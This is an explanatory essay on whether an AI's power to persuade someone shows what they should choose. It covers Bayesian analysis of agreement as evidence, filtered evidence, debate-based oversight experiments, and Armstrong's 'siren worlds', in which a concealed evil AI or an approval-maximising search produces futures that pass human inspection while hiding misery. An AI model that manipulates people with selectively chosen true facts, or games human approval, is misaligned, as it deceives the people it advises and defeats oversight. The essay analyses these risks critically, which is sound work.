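# Can an AI's Power to Persuade People Show What They Should Choose?

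## What would it mean to let persuasion decide, and why would anyone want to?

The persuasion criterion is the rule that an outcome is right for a person if an artificial intelligence (AI) can persuade them to accept it. Suppose a 41-year-old nurse asks an AI adviser what to do with the next ten years of her life. The adviser knows her finances, her medical history and most of what she has written to her friends. It proposes that she leave her job, sell her flat and retrain as a boatbuilder abroad. She laughs at first, but after an hour in which the adviser answers each of her objections, she thinks the plan is a good one. The plan goes ahead solely because she came to accept it, and the adviser would have dropped it if she hadn't.

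People already act on AI advice about matters of this kind, though usually smaller ones. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of them reported having followed its advice. That figure probably overstates how many did, since 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies also reported following advice. Still, among the people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had done what the model suggested.

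People can find an adviser convincing without changing their minds. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI, after talking to another human, or with no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. Their donations did not differ across the groups. Under the persuasion criterion only the decision counts, so these advisers did not, on average, persuade people.

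### Persuasion, manipulation and truth-tracking

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, wants or decides by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word about as broadly. It distinguishes persuasion from coercion, which works through threats or incentives that nobody could resist, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. It also distinguishes two kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, for instance by playing on a known bias or misrepresenting the facts.

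Philosophers disagree about where to draw that line, including whether manipulation has to be covert. A single conversation often contains both kinds. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about his body.

A process is truth-tracking if it leads to a belief more often when the belief is true than when it is false. A pregnancy test is truth-tracking even though it sometimes errs. In the nurse's case, the belief is "this plan is good for me". Suppose the adviser could persuade her to accept nine in ten of the good plans it might propose but only two in ten of the bad ones. Her agreement would then be evidence, though not proof, that a plan is good. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, brought the term into this debate in a 2017 comment under his post *Hacking humans*. He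 doubted that a process could be truth-tracking if an AI could use it to convince anyone of anything.

The fairness of a method doesn't determine whether its conclusion is true. The coach who shames his client into exercising has manipulated him into something that is probably good for him. In another example from El-Sayed and colleagues, honest reasons lead someone to serve a child a nutritious meal, but that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

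### Four forms of the criterion

"The AI can bring her to accept it" is loose wording that covers at least four different arrangements. To distinguish them, we can write A(o) for the probability that the nurse would accept option o once the AI had made its best case for it.

In the story above, the criterion takes the form of actual agreement. The plan goes ahead after the AI talks with her and she says yes. The AI may have proposed boatbuilding for other reasons, such as a forecast of her income or health, and the need for her agreement gives her a veto over the plan.

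Hypothetical agreement skips the conversation. The AI predicts that A(o) is high, meaning that she would be persuaded if it argued with her, and treats that prediction as sufficient. This is convenient when there are too many decisions to discuss, or when the person is asleep or not yet born. It also removes her veto, because the outcome now depends entirely on the AI's model of her. Extrapolated volition, meaning what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more valid arguments and understood themselves better, is similar but sets stricter conditions on how the person reaches the answer.

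An agreement search goes further and uses A(o) to choose the plan. The AI considers every option it can think of, including careers, countries and marriages, and picks the one with the highest A(o). It suggests boatbuilding because that came out as the option she would most readily accept, not because of a separate forecast of her income or health.

The last form is human approval as a training signal. People rate a model's outputs, and developers then train the model to make highly rated kinds of output more likely. Nobody calculates A(o) for any particular person, but the resulting system is shaped by what people approved of when they saw it. Much of the training of today's chatbots works in roughly this way.

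Real proposals mix these forms. Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, described in *Abstract approval-direction* an agent that picks whichever action a has the highest V(a), the extent to which its human operator would consider a to be a good action "upon reflection". That is a search over hypothetical approval. His preferred way of building the agent, supervised learning from judgments people have actually made, also uses approval as a training signal. The approval comes from the operator's own reflection, with help from AI systems, and he nowhere suggests that an AI should argue the operator into it. His proposal is therefore similar to the persuasion criterion but distinct from it, and his defence of it is the best available source for part of the case that follows.

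### The case for it

The most immediate attraction is consent. An adviser that has to convince the nurse cannot sell her flat without her agreement, and has to deal with her as someone who weighs reasons. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, the standard view in bioethics is that rational persuasion is always permissible because it appeals to people's capacity for reason. They also cite the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted an ideal public debate to have "no force except that of the better argument". If an AI instead worked out what was best for the nurse and did it without convincing her, many people would feel that it had wronged her, even if it were right every time.

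Respected institutions rely on something similar. Lawyers argue before a jury, and the verdict settles what the court does. A surgeon explains an operation and normally needs the patient's agreement before going ahead. Candidates campaign, and those who persuade enough voters take office. The jurors, patients and voters don't have to be experts. But in these institutions, agreement only gives a decision authority, and a guilty verdict does not make the defendant guilty. Under the persuasion criterion, agreement also shows that the outcome is right. A defender of the criterion can reply that trial by jury would be very odd if what convinces jurors had no connection with what happened.

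It is also hard to say what "right" means. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, points out that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer. The boatbuilding plan, for example, can't be checked against a known answer. An AI built to maximise a fixed formula for human welfare needs the formula before it starts, and a mistake in the formula affects everything the AI does. Christiano argues that a designer who relies on approval instead doesn't have to commit to a particular theory of rational decision, or even to the idea that a number can represent how good an outcome is. If a theory turns out to have repugnant consequences, the operator sees them and disapproves. One of his examples is an AI that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. He writes that "it doesn't take a genius" to see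 that the human will not approve.

He also argues that a person can judge an AI's choice without knowing how it will turn out. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To judge the choice well enough to guide the AI, a person only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the AI's evidence. For that she needs the same evidence and about as much time to think as the AI has. An honest adviser can supply the evidence by explaining what it knows, which puts the nurse in a position to judge its recommendation even though neither of them can see ten years ahead.

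Explanation matters more as AI systems get further ahead of the people they advise. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans across the board, would probably have options that humans could not have imagined. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he imagines humans serving ants. In one story, the humans are only allowed to pass on information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. In another, the humans are allowed to act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse.

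If AI systems may do only what people already understand, people lose most of the help those systems could give. Christiano described this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them. Persuasion looks like a middle course. The AI may propose anything, provided it can explain the proposal until the people concerned accept it. They could not have thought of the proposal themselves and cannot test it unaided, so the AI's explanation may be their only basis for judging it.

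Conitzer does not draw this conclusion, and his stories support only part of it. The ants never understand what an antifungal is, however patiently anyone explains it, and he thinks humans might be equally unable to understand some of a superintelligence's options. The argument depends on there being options that people would not come up with themselves but can understand with help. Conitzer does consider a future in which AI gets only somewhat ahead and people could still usefully weigh in on decisions, with a lot of effort and assistance, but he sees no good reason to be confident that this will happen.

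### If it can convince a sceptic

A bolder argument treats agreement as evidence, rather than just as respectful and practical. An apparently anonymous question posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, *could a superintelligence out argue a doomer*, makes this argument directly. The poster imagines a superintelligence trying to change the mind of an intelligent, confident "doomer", someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It must use "only persuasion", without bribes, blackmail or nanobots rearranging his brain. If it can rationally convince him that doom is unlikely, the poster reasons, then doom probably is unlikely. If it cannot, then there is a limit to how persuasive a superintelligence can be, even though doomers often cite persuasion as one way such a machine could take over.

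The poster offered this as "an interesting thought" and invited criticism. One of the first replies noted that a great deal depends on the word "rationally", and the set-up bars physical interference and bribery without saying what makes persuasion rational. But the intuition behind it is ordinary. A sceptic looks for flaws, and a false claim should have more of them. If someone who is clever, well informed and strongly inclined to disagree ends up agreeing, most people would count that in the claim's favour. The nurse is this sort of sceptic about her own life. She knows things that appear in no record, such as how she felt the last time she lived far from her sister, and the plan has to be consistent with them to persuade her.

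A little evidence suggests that people respond to the quality of the reasons an AI gives them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice. A defender of the criterion would hope for this pattern, although well-justified advice is not necessarily good advice.

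### An assumption more often than a proposal

Hardly anyone defends the persuasion criterion directly. It appears as an assumption in proposals about something else. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and suggested building AI as a "tool" instead of an "agent". The post *Tools versus agents* compares his instructions for the two. Both systems calculate which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool summarises its calculation in a user-friendly way, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery in the summary. He did not claim that a convincing summary proves the action right. But if the user acts whenever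 the summary convinces her, and has no other way to check it, then convincing her is the only test the action has to pass.

Armstrong came closer to an explicit version in *humans as a truth channel*, a design for getting an AI to tell people the truth. One AI explains to a human what the world would look like if some event happened. A second AI, which cannot otherwise interact with the human, then puts a randomly chosen yes-or-no question about that subject into words the human can follow. Both AIs are scored on the accuracy of the human's answer. Because the first AI does not know which question is coming, it does best by giving the human a good general understanding. Here too the AI is judged by the state of a human mind after a conversation, but the score depends on what the human has understood, whether or not she likes it.

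## Why does agreement tell us nothing if the persuader could have won it for anything?

Stuart Armstrong's argument comes from a comment thread under his post *Hacking humans*. He remarked there that people often judge a method of persuasion by how well it works. A quiet, rational chat of twenty minutes seems fine, raving to a large mob seems dubious, and keeping someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same message counts as brainwashing. He worried that an AI could use only the acceptable methods and still change people as much as the dubious ones do. A commenter called Dagon asked when such influence would be bad, and whether Armstrong also wanted to stop AI from changing people the way universities change students.

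Armstrong argued that if an AI can convince any human of any belief while communicating under certain conditions, such as "text only" or "no false statements", then those conditions don't constrain its power enough, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. The argument doesn't depend on whether the AI's methods are fair. It would apply equally to a human with the same ability. Some commenters doubted that an AI would be much more persuasive than a charismatic person.

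### No constraint, and no choice

Only the conclusion about constraint follows directly. Suppose the nurse's adviser is an unrestricted persuader that can get her to accept any plan in an hour's conversation. Acting only on plans she accepts was meant to exclude some plans, but now it excludes none. A(o), her probability of accepting an option, is close to 1 for boatbuilding, for staying in her job and for giving her savings to a stranger. She still has a veto, but she will never use it. Something other than the need for her agreement would have to stop the AI from ruining her, such as the AI's own goals or a law that protects her savings.

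An AI that can convince people of falsehoods might never do so, in which case the beliefs it produced would all be true. This may be why Armstrong wrote that the process was "unlikely" to be truth-tracking, rather than that it couldn't be. But the nurse's agreement still can't show her whether she has been talking to an AI like that, since she would have agreed either way.

If the AI can convince the nurse of anything, it can convince her that she should leave her job or that she should stay. The persuasion criterion then approves both plans, though she can't carry out both. Armstrong did not spell out this consequence in the comment. Under hypothetical agreement, where the AI only predicts what she would accept, many incompatible plans pass. Under actual agreement, one plan goes ahead, but only because the AI happened to argue for it, so the AI makes the choice and the criterion doesn't.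 If the AI argued the other side a month later, she would change her mind again.

A defender could point out that several plans can be right for the same person, just as several restaurants can be good places for dinner. If the AI could win her agreement only to good plans, it wouldn't matter much which one it argued for. But an unrestricted persuader could also get her to agree to give her savings to a stranger.

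Something like this happens to people who read widely in a field they don't know. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* when he was young. It seemed obviously correct, but so did the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other crackpots. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, could not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and that feeling convinced by a theory about it was no guide to whether the theory was true.

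Armstrong added that his condition is sufficient for C to fail but not necessary. An AI might be unable to persuade the nurse to accept most plans but still be able to persuade her to accept the one it wants. Suppose nothing it said could make her agree to become an accountant, but she would agree to anything that sounded like an adventure. An AI that wanted her out of the country could still persuade her to go by making the move sound like an adventure. So evidence that some people resist some claims would show that the AI is not an unrestricted persuader, but it would not show that their agreement protects them.

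### How much one agreement is worth

Persuasive power comes in degrees, and with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, we can work out how strong the evidence from an agreement is at each degree. In *How to sort evidence from B.S*, Greenberg and M. recommend asking how many times more likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, a number called the likelihood ratio. A common mistake is to ask instead whether the observation is consistent with the hypothesis. The nurse's agreement is consistent with the plan being good, but it is also consistent with a bad plan and a skilled adviser.

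Written out for her case, Bayes' rule is:

P(good | yes) = P(yes | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(yes | good) × P(good) + P(yes | bad) × P(bad)]

Here P(good) is the probability that the plan is good before we know her answer, and P(good | yes) is the probability once we know she has said yes. If half of the plans the AI might propose are good, P(good) is 0.5. If the AI persuades her to accept 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, P(good | yes) is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.67. If a much better persuader succeeds with 99% of good plans and 97% of bad ones, P(good | yes) is only about 0.505, barely above the original 0.5.

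The table gives these two cases and three others, all starting from a probability of 0.5.

| Good plans she accepts | Bad plans she accepts | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance the plan is good after a yes | Chance the plan is good after a no | How often she says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% | 45% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% | 25% | 40% |
| 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 50.5% | 25% | 2% |
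| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | – | never |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 33% | 64% | 55% |

A refusal is equally strong evidence against a plan whether the AI succeeds with 99% of good plans and 97% of bad ones, or with 80% and 40%. In both cases it cuts the probability that the plan is good to 25%, but the stronger persuader is rarely refused. "Yes Requires the Possibility of No", a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant that LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* lists, states the general point in its title.

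The bottom row of the table describes an adviser who has a modest success rate and finds it easier to persuade people of bad plans than good ones. The nurse's agreement is then evidence against the plan, even though the adviser is not an unrestricted persuader. The criterion can therefore also fail when Armstrong's condition does not hold.

The starting probability also matters, and one half is too high if most of the ways a person could spend ten years would suit her badly. If only one plan in twenty is good, and the AI can persuade her to accept 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, her acceptance raises the chance that a plan is good from 5% to about 10%, so it is still probably bad.

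Agreement is strong evidence for a plan only if the AI can seldom win agreement to bad ones. The likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the AI's success rate with bad plans, because its success rate with good plans can't exceed 100%. If it succeeds with 97% of bad plans, the ratio is at most 1.03, however well it explains the good ones. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes a limit on such errors in its conditions for accepting a claim from a language model. The review procedure must accept a false claim with probability at most some small δ, whatever strategy the model uses, and accept a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. With δ at 0.05 and γ at 0.2, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of at least 16, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 94%. If the persuader is unrestricted, no one can guarantee a δ below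 1. The paper also covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and "boatbuilding would be good for her" may not be one.

Ordinary persuaders are far from able to win agreement for any claim they like. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the pseudonymous blogger dkl9 (2023) points out that making a convincing argument is hard work, and that for many false claims a clever person with ordinary resources can't do it. A convincing argument is therefore some evidence for its conclusion. dkl9 says that a person who finds false claims as convincing as true ones is "convinced by the wrong things". This seems right about lawyers and salespeople, and it explains why agreement is some evidence in everyday life. It doesn't count against Armstrong's argument, which assumes that making a convincing argument is no longer hard.

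How close present AI systems are to being able to win agreement for anything is an empirical question. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) notes that true claims may have more and better evidence behind them, but that an AI promoting a false claim can make up whatever would be most convincing. Experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found an advantage for true claims only where people were already confident of their view.

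When the ratio is close to 1, the correct response is to ignore the persuasion. Alexander says that if a false argument sounds just as convincing to him as a true one, he should stick with what he believed before. When someone brings him a new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. He thinks this is a sensible habit for most people, but he also sees a drawback. The few who never acquire it are more likely to fall for bad ideas, but they are also the only people who can find out that something everybody believes is wrong. If the nurse treated her AI adviser this way, she would turn down anything unfamiliar, so it would no longer be an unrestricted persuader. She would also turn down the good plans that she could never have thought of, which were a large part of the case for letting an AI persuade people.

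### If the AI argues only for good plans

The calculations so far treat the plan as a random draw from the good and bad ones, but an AI adviser chooses what to argue for, and it may choose well. Suppose the AI first works out which plans would be good for the nurse and argues only for those. Every plan she accepts is then good, even though the AI could have talked her into a bad one. Her agreement is therefore a perfectly reliable sign of a good plan, and the persuasion criterion is right every time.

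Agreement is a reliable sign here, but only because the AI usually chooses good plans to begin with. Suppose an AI picks good plans to argue for 90% of the time, and wins agreement for 99% of the good ones and 97% of the bad ones. If it proposes boatbuilding to someone, the chance that boatbuilding is good for her is 90% before it gives any reasons and 90.2% after she agrees. Nearly all the evidence that the plan is good therefore comes from how the AI chose it, and her agreement adds almost nothing.

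Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* makes this point with a story that, like Christiano's example, has two boxes and one diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp are evidence that a box holds the diamond. A "clever arguer" offers his services to the owners of both boxes, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. Then he fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out those that favour box A.

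In Yudkowsky's example, the arguer wrote the sentence at the bottom of his sheet because of the bid, so it is evidence about who paid more. Its connection with the diamond was fixed when he wrote it, and nothing he adds above it can change how often such sentences are true. Yudkowsky contrasts him with a curious inquirer, who lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them and only then writes down an 85% probability that the diamond is in box B. Her conclusion could be worded much like his, but it is evidence about the diamond because she would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

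An AI that argues only for good plans first investigates with an open mind which plan is good, then argues for the plan it chose as persuasively as it can. All the information about whether the plan is good comes from the investigation.

In experiments with language models too, the judges' accuracy depended mainly on which answer the persuader chose to argue for. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had one model, the consultant, argue for one of two answers to a question. A second model, usually a weaker one, questioned the consultant and then judged which answer was right. In one version, they counted only the cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have given itself. That answer was right on 88% of questions about a text the judge could not see, 84% of questions in areas such as mathematics and logic, and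 71% of questions with images. The judges were equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, and they scored well when it had picked the right answer and badly when it hadn't.

These judges were language models standing in for people, and all the models are now old. Kenton and colleagues also note that the questions the consultant got wrong were probably harder than the rest, which would make its mistakes harder to catch. Even so, they warn that developers who used such verdicts to train the consultant would risk reinforcing its mistakes, because the judge would approve of them.

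When someone else decides which side the consultant takes, the judge can no longer rely on the consultant's choice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Stronger consultants won more agreement, but the judges became less accurate, because greater persuasive power helped the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Michael and colleagues (2023) in which many of the judges' errors arose because human consultants had obscured the relevant evidence.

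So anyone who relies on the nurse's agreement with an unrestricted persuader is relying on the AI's choice of what to argue for. That can be reasonable, for example if the AI has a long record of proposing plans that turned out well, or if its developers can show that it gains nothing from sending people abroad. But those reasons would be just as good if the AI had given her the plan without arguing for it. Her agreement still matters as consent, but it is no reason to think that the plan is right.

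A human adviser who needs his client's agreement often has a reason not to propose a bad plan, because he expects the client to see through it. An AI that expects to persuade a person of any plan has no such reason. Armstrong's design in *humans as a truth channel* tries to give the AI a different reason by scoring it on the accuracy of the person's answers, so that it gains nothing by convincing her of something false. He accepted that the design would fail against an AI that completely overwhelmed the person's independence.

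### True facts, chosen by someone else

The nurse hears reasons before she agrees, and some of them may be facts she can confirm. If C forbids false statements, it might seem that those facts must count for something even if her agreement doesn't.

The facts an AI presents do count, but how much depends on how the AI selected them. LessWrong writers use the term "filtered evidence" for facts that someone has picked because they support a conclusion. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the example of a biased coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two times in three or one that lands tails two times in three. He flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how he chose which flips to report.

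A little arithmetic bears him out:

- If he had settled on the fourth, sixth and ninth flips before tossing the coin, the probability that it favours heads is 89%.
- If he reports every head he sees, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%.
- If he wants people to believe that the coin favours heads, and names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59%.
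- If he does the same with a hundred flips to choose from, he will almost always find three heads whichever coin it is, and the probability is 50%.

He makes the same true statement in every one of these cases, so a listener who took it at face value would be 89% sure each time that the coin favours heads. If he had named three tails instead, she would have been just as sure that it favours tails, and in most sets of ten flips he could have named either. So a speaker who never says anything false can make a trusting listener believe either of two incompatible claims. A rule against lying would not stop an AI from being an unrestricted persuader of people like her.

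The nurse's adviser has far more to choose from than a hundred flips, because it has read most of what she has written to her friends. To persuade her to build boats, it can remind her of the holiday when she said she had never been happier than on the water. To persuade her to stay, it can find the letter in which she wrote that her patients were the best part of her week. Both reminders would be accurate, and she would recognise them.

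Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to dismiss every argument one dislikes. A blue stamp on box B is still evidence that box B holds the diamond. In *The Bottom Line* he adds that the cleverest arguer in the world may point out that the sun is shining, "and yet it is still probably daytime". Someone who already knows the subject well also has no reason to think an opponent is hiding facts she hasn't seen. The danger is greatest for someone hearing about a question for the first time and from one side only.

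It also matters who picks the question. If the nurse asks what the course costs and whether she could pay her rent during it, she is like someone who named the fourth, sixth and ninth flips in advance. As long as the AI has to answer and she can check what it says, it can't choose a more favourable question for her, so the answers give her some evidence about the plan. But the AI must not have led her to ask those questions, and that is hard to ensure when it has been talking to her for an hour.

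### A listener who knows the persuader's strategy

The trusting listener makes the obvious mistake of ignoring why she is hearing these facts and not others. Economists have studied listeners who never make this mistake. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and considers people who understand how that information came about and reason perfectly about it. Such people have some protection from a persuader, though less than one might expect.

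*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to be right and minds convicting an innocent person as much as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including whom to subpoena, what forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

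Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 times. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 people and is right every time. The prosecutor wants more convictions, so he designs an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, which is 30 people from each group. When the judge sees an incriminating result, Bayes' rule gives a probability of guilt of 30/60, or exactly 0.5, and she convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

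The prosecutor can't get more convictions than this. If his investigation incriminated even one more innocent person, only 30 of the 61 people with incriminating results would be guilty. The probability of guilt would be 49%, and the judge would acquit them all. He does best by making her just confident enough of guilt that she no longer prefers to acquit.

The prosecutor has persuaded her 60 times, but by her own standard her decisions are no better than if there had been no investigation, even though the results were honest and she had full knowledge. She convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70 times out of 100, as she would have been if she had acquitted everyone. Her 30 mistakes are now innocent people in prison instead of guilty people who went free.

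This failure differs from the one in Armstrong's argument. The judge's verdicts track the truth, since she convicts all of the guilty and only 43% of the innocent. An incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, so it raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 50%, and half of the people she convicts are innocent. Agreement can therefore be evidence and still leave the person who agrees no better off, if the persuader has made the evidence just strong enough to win her over.

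Demanding more proof still gains the judge nothing if she applies the standard she really holds. Suppose she thinks that convicting an innocent person is four times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.8. The prosecutor's best investigation would then incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and, on average, 7.5 innocent ones. There are far fewer wrongful convictions, but each counts four times, so together they do as much harm as acquitting all 30 guilty defendants. She would gain if she could commit to a stricter standard than the one she really holds, because the prosecutor would have to design a more accurate investigation to meet it.

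The judge in this example is rational, and she does no worse than she would with no information, because she can always ignore the investigation and acquit. Her rationality also limits how often anyone can persuade her. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that her possible beliefs after the investigation, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the belief she began with. Here she ends up 50% sure of guilt six times in ten and 0% sure four times in ten, which averages 30%. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, a prosecutor could persuade her to convict at most 20% of defendants. He would not gain by lying or hiding results either, because a judge who knew he might do so would allow for it.

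So no AI could be an unrestricted persuader of someone like this judge. If it could argue equally well for a claim and for its opposite, she would know that, and its arguments would not change her belief. Armstrong's condition can hold only for people who reason imperfectly or who don't know how the persuader chooses what to tell them.

That covers everyone who talks to an AI adviser. The judge knows what the prosecutor investigated, and she hears the result whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real cases that come close to this, such as clinical trials. Researchers must register a trial publicly before they enrol patients if they want a major medical journal to consider the results. The nurse has no such register. She doesn't know what forecasts her adviser ran before it proposed boatbuilding, or whether it dropped the ones that came out badly, so she can't tell how much weight to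 give the ones it showed her.

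## What happens when a system searches for the option people will most readily accept?

So far, the nurse's adviser has chosen a plan before arguing for it. In an agreement search, it starts without one and proposes whichever plan she is most likely to accept. The adviser doesn't need to be persuasive or mean her any harm, and it could be limited to describing each plan plainly. But she might agree to boatbuilding for many reasons other than its being good for her.

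In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong examined an extreme version of this search, in which people choose between whole futures instead of careers.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

He begins with a superintelligent AI that is evil and has managed to hide it. The people who run it allow it only to design possible futures and show them to people, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve of a future, the plan produces exactly that future. The AI's programming forces it to do all of this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which futures to show.

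People judge each future by what Armstrong calls their inspection criteria. These include their values and preferences, how they follow up first impressions, the measures they use to summarise what they see, and any clever check they devise to find out what is really going on. Even together, these criteria are much simpler than a whole future universe, so a future can satisfy all of them and still contain a great deal they don't cover. The AI designs a future that passes inspection and fills the rest of it with as much misery as it can. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

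He thought he might fall for an option that looked complicated, wrong and scary at first, but hinted at something more. Looking further, he would find patterns that seemed to confirm his own half-formed ideas about a worthwhile life. Whenever he had a doubt, he would find new proof of how well the AI understood him. He might keep looking for years, feeling that he was growing wiser. The option would involve suffering all along, at a level of complexity that no human mind could grasp.

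Armstrong then drops the AI from the argument, since he needed it only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, anyone who searches through all possible futures and ranks them by the same criteria will find siren worlds near the top, even though nobody designed them to deceive. One commenter objected that no computer could search whole universes, so siren worlds couldn't seduce anyone. Armstrong answered that a more likely case is an AI that simulates the consequences of its own choice and lets people glance at the result before they approve it.

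Siren worlds should be much rarer than futures that are both attractive and good, because a siren world has to contain both its horrors and the machinery that conceals them. Armstrong accepts that they are rare, but a search for approval can go wrong even if nobody hides anything, because it selects futures for how good they seem. He calls a future that ranks very high on this scale a marketing world. In a comment, he imagines two superintelligences competing for the higher score from an outside observer. One looks after independently happy people and doesn't compel them to do anything. The other has puppets that can appear to feel whatever it likes, and it controls them so well that the observer can't tell. The one with puppets will score higher, because people who are really happy don't spend their time demonstrating it to onlookers.

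A marketing plan for the nurse might include a workshop overlooking a harbour, a start date on her birthday and a teacher who reminds her of her father. None of this is false or secret. But the view doubles her rent, and the AI picked the teacher for the resemblance rather than his teaching.

Armstrong describes the problem as a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He also explains why extra checks don't remove the problem. If people filter futures with a summary score, then run an automated check, and then inspect the remaining futures themselves, the search will favour whatever scores well, passes the check and appeals to the inspectors.

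### How much quality a search can find

A simple model shows how much this matters. Each plan has a true quality and a power to impress that is independent of that quality. A plan's appeal is the sum of the two, and the more appealing a plan is, the more likely the nurse is to accept it. The AI considers a number of plans and proposes the most appealing one.

Let quality follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One unit is then one standard deviation of quality. About one plan in six is more than one unit better than average, and one in 44 is more than two units better. Let the power to impress follow a normal distribution too, with an average of 0 and variance v. If m is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve, the expected quality of the winning plan is:

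expected quality = m ÷ √(1 + v)

For 1,000 plans, m is about 3.24. If the power to impress varies as much as quality does (v = 1), the winner has an expected quality of 3.24 ÷ √2, or about 2.3. If v is 9, meaning the power to impress has three times the standard deviation of quality, the expected quality is 3.24 ÷ √10, or about 1.0.

| Plans considered | AI sees quality directly | v = 1 | v = 9 | v = 1, with rare tricks |
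|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

When v is 9, the winner out of 1,000 plans has an appeal of about 10, of which only about 1 is quality. The nurse would expect an exceptional plan and get one that is moderately better than average. About one time in seven, the winner would be worse than an average plan. She would still do better to take it than to pick a plan at random.

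Quality keeps rising as the search widens in both of these columns because of a property of the bell curve. On average, a fixed share of a plan's appeal comes from its quality, however appealing the plan is. That share is one half if v is 1 and one tenth if v is 9. More appeal therefore always means more expected quality, although much of the extra appeal comes from the power to impress.

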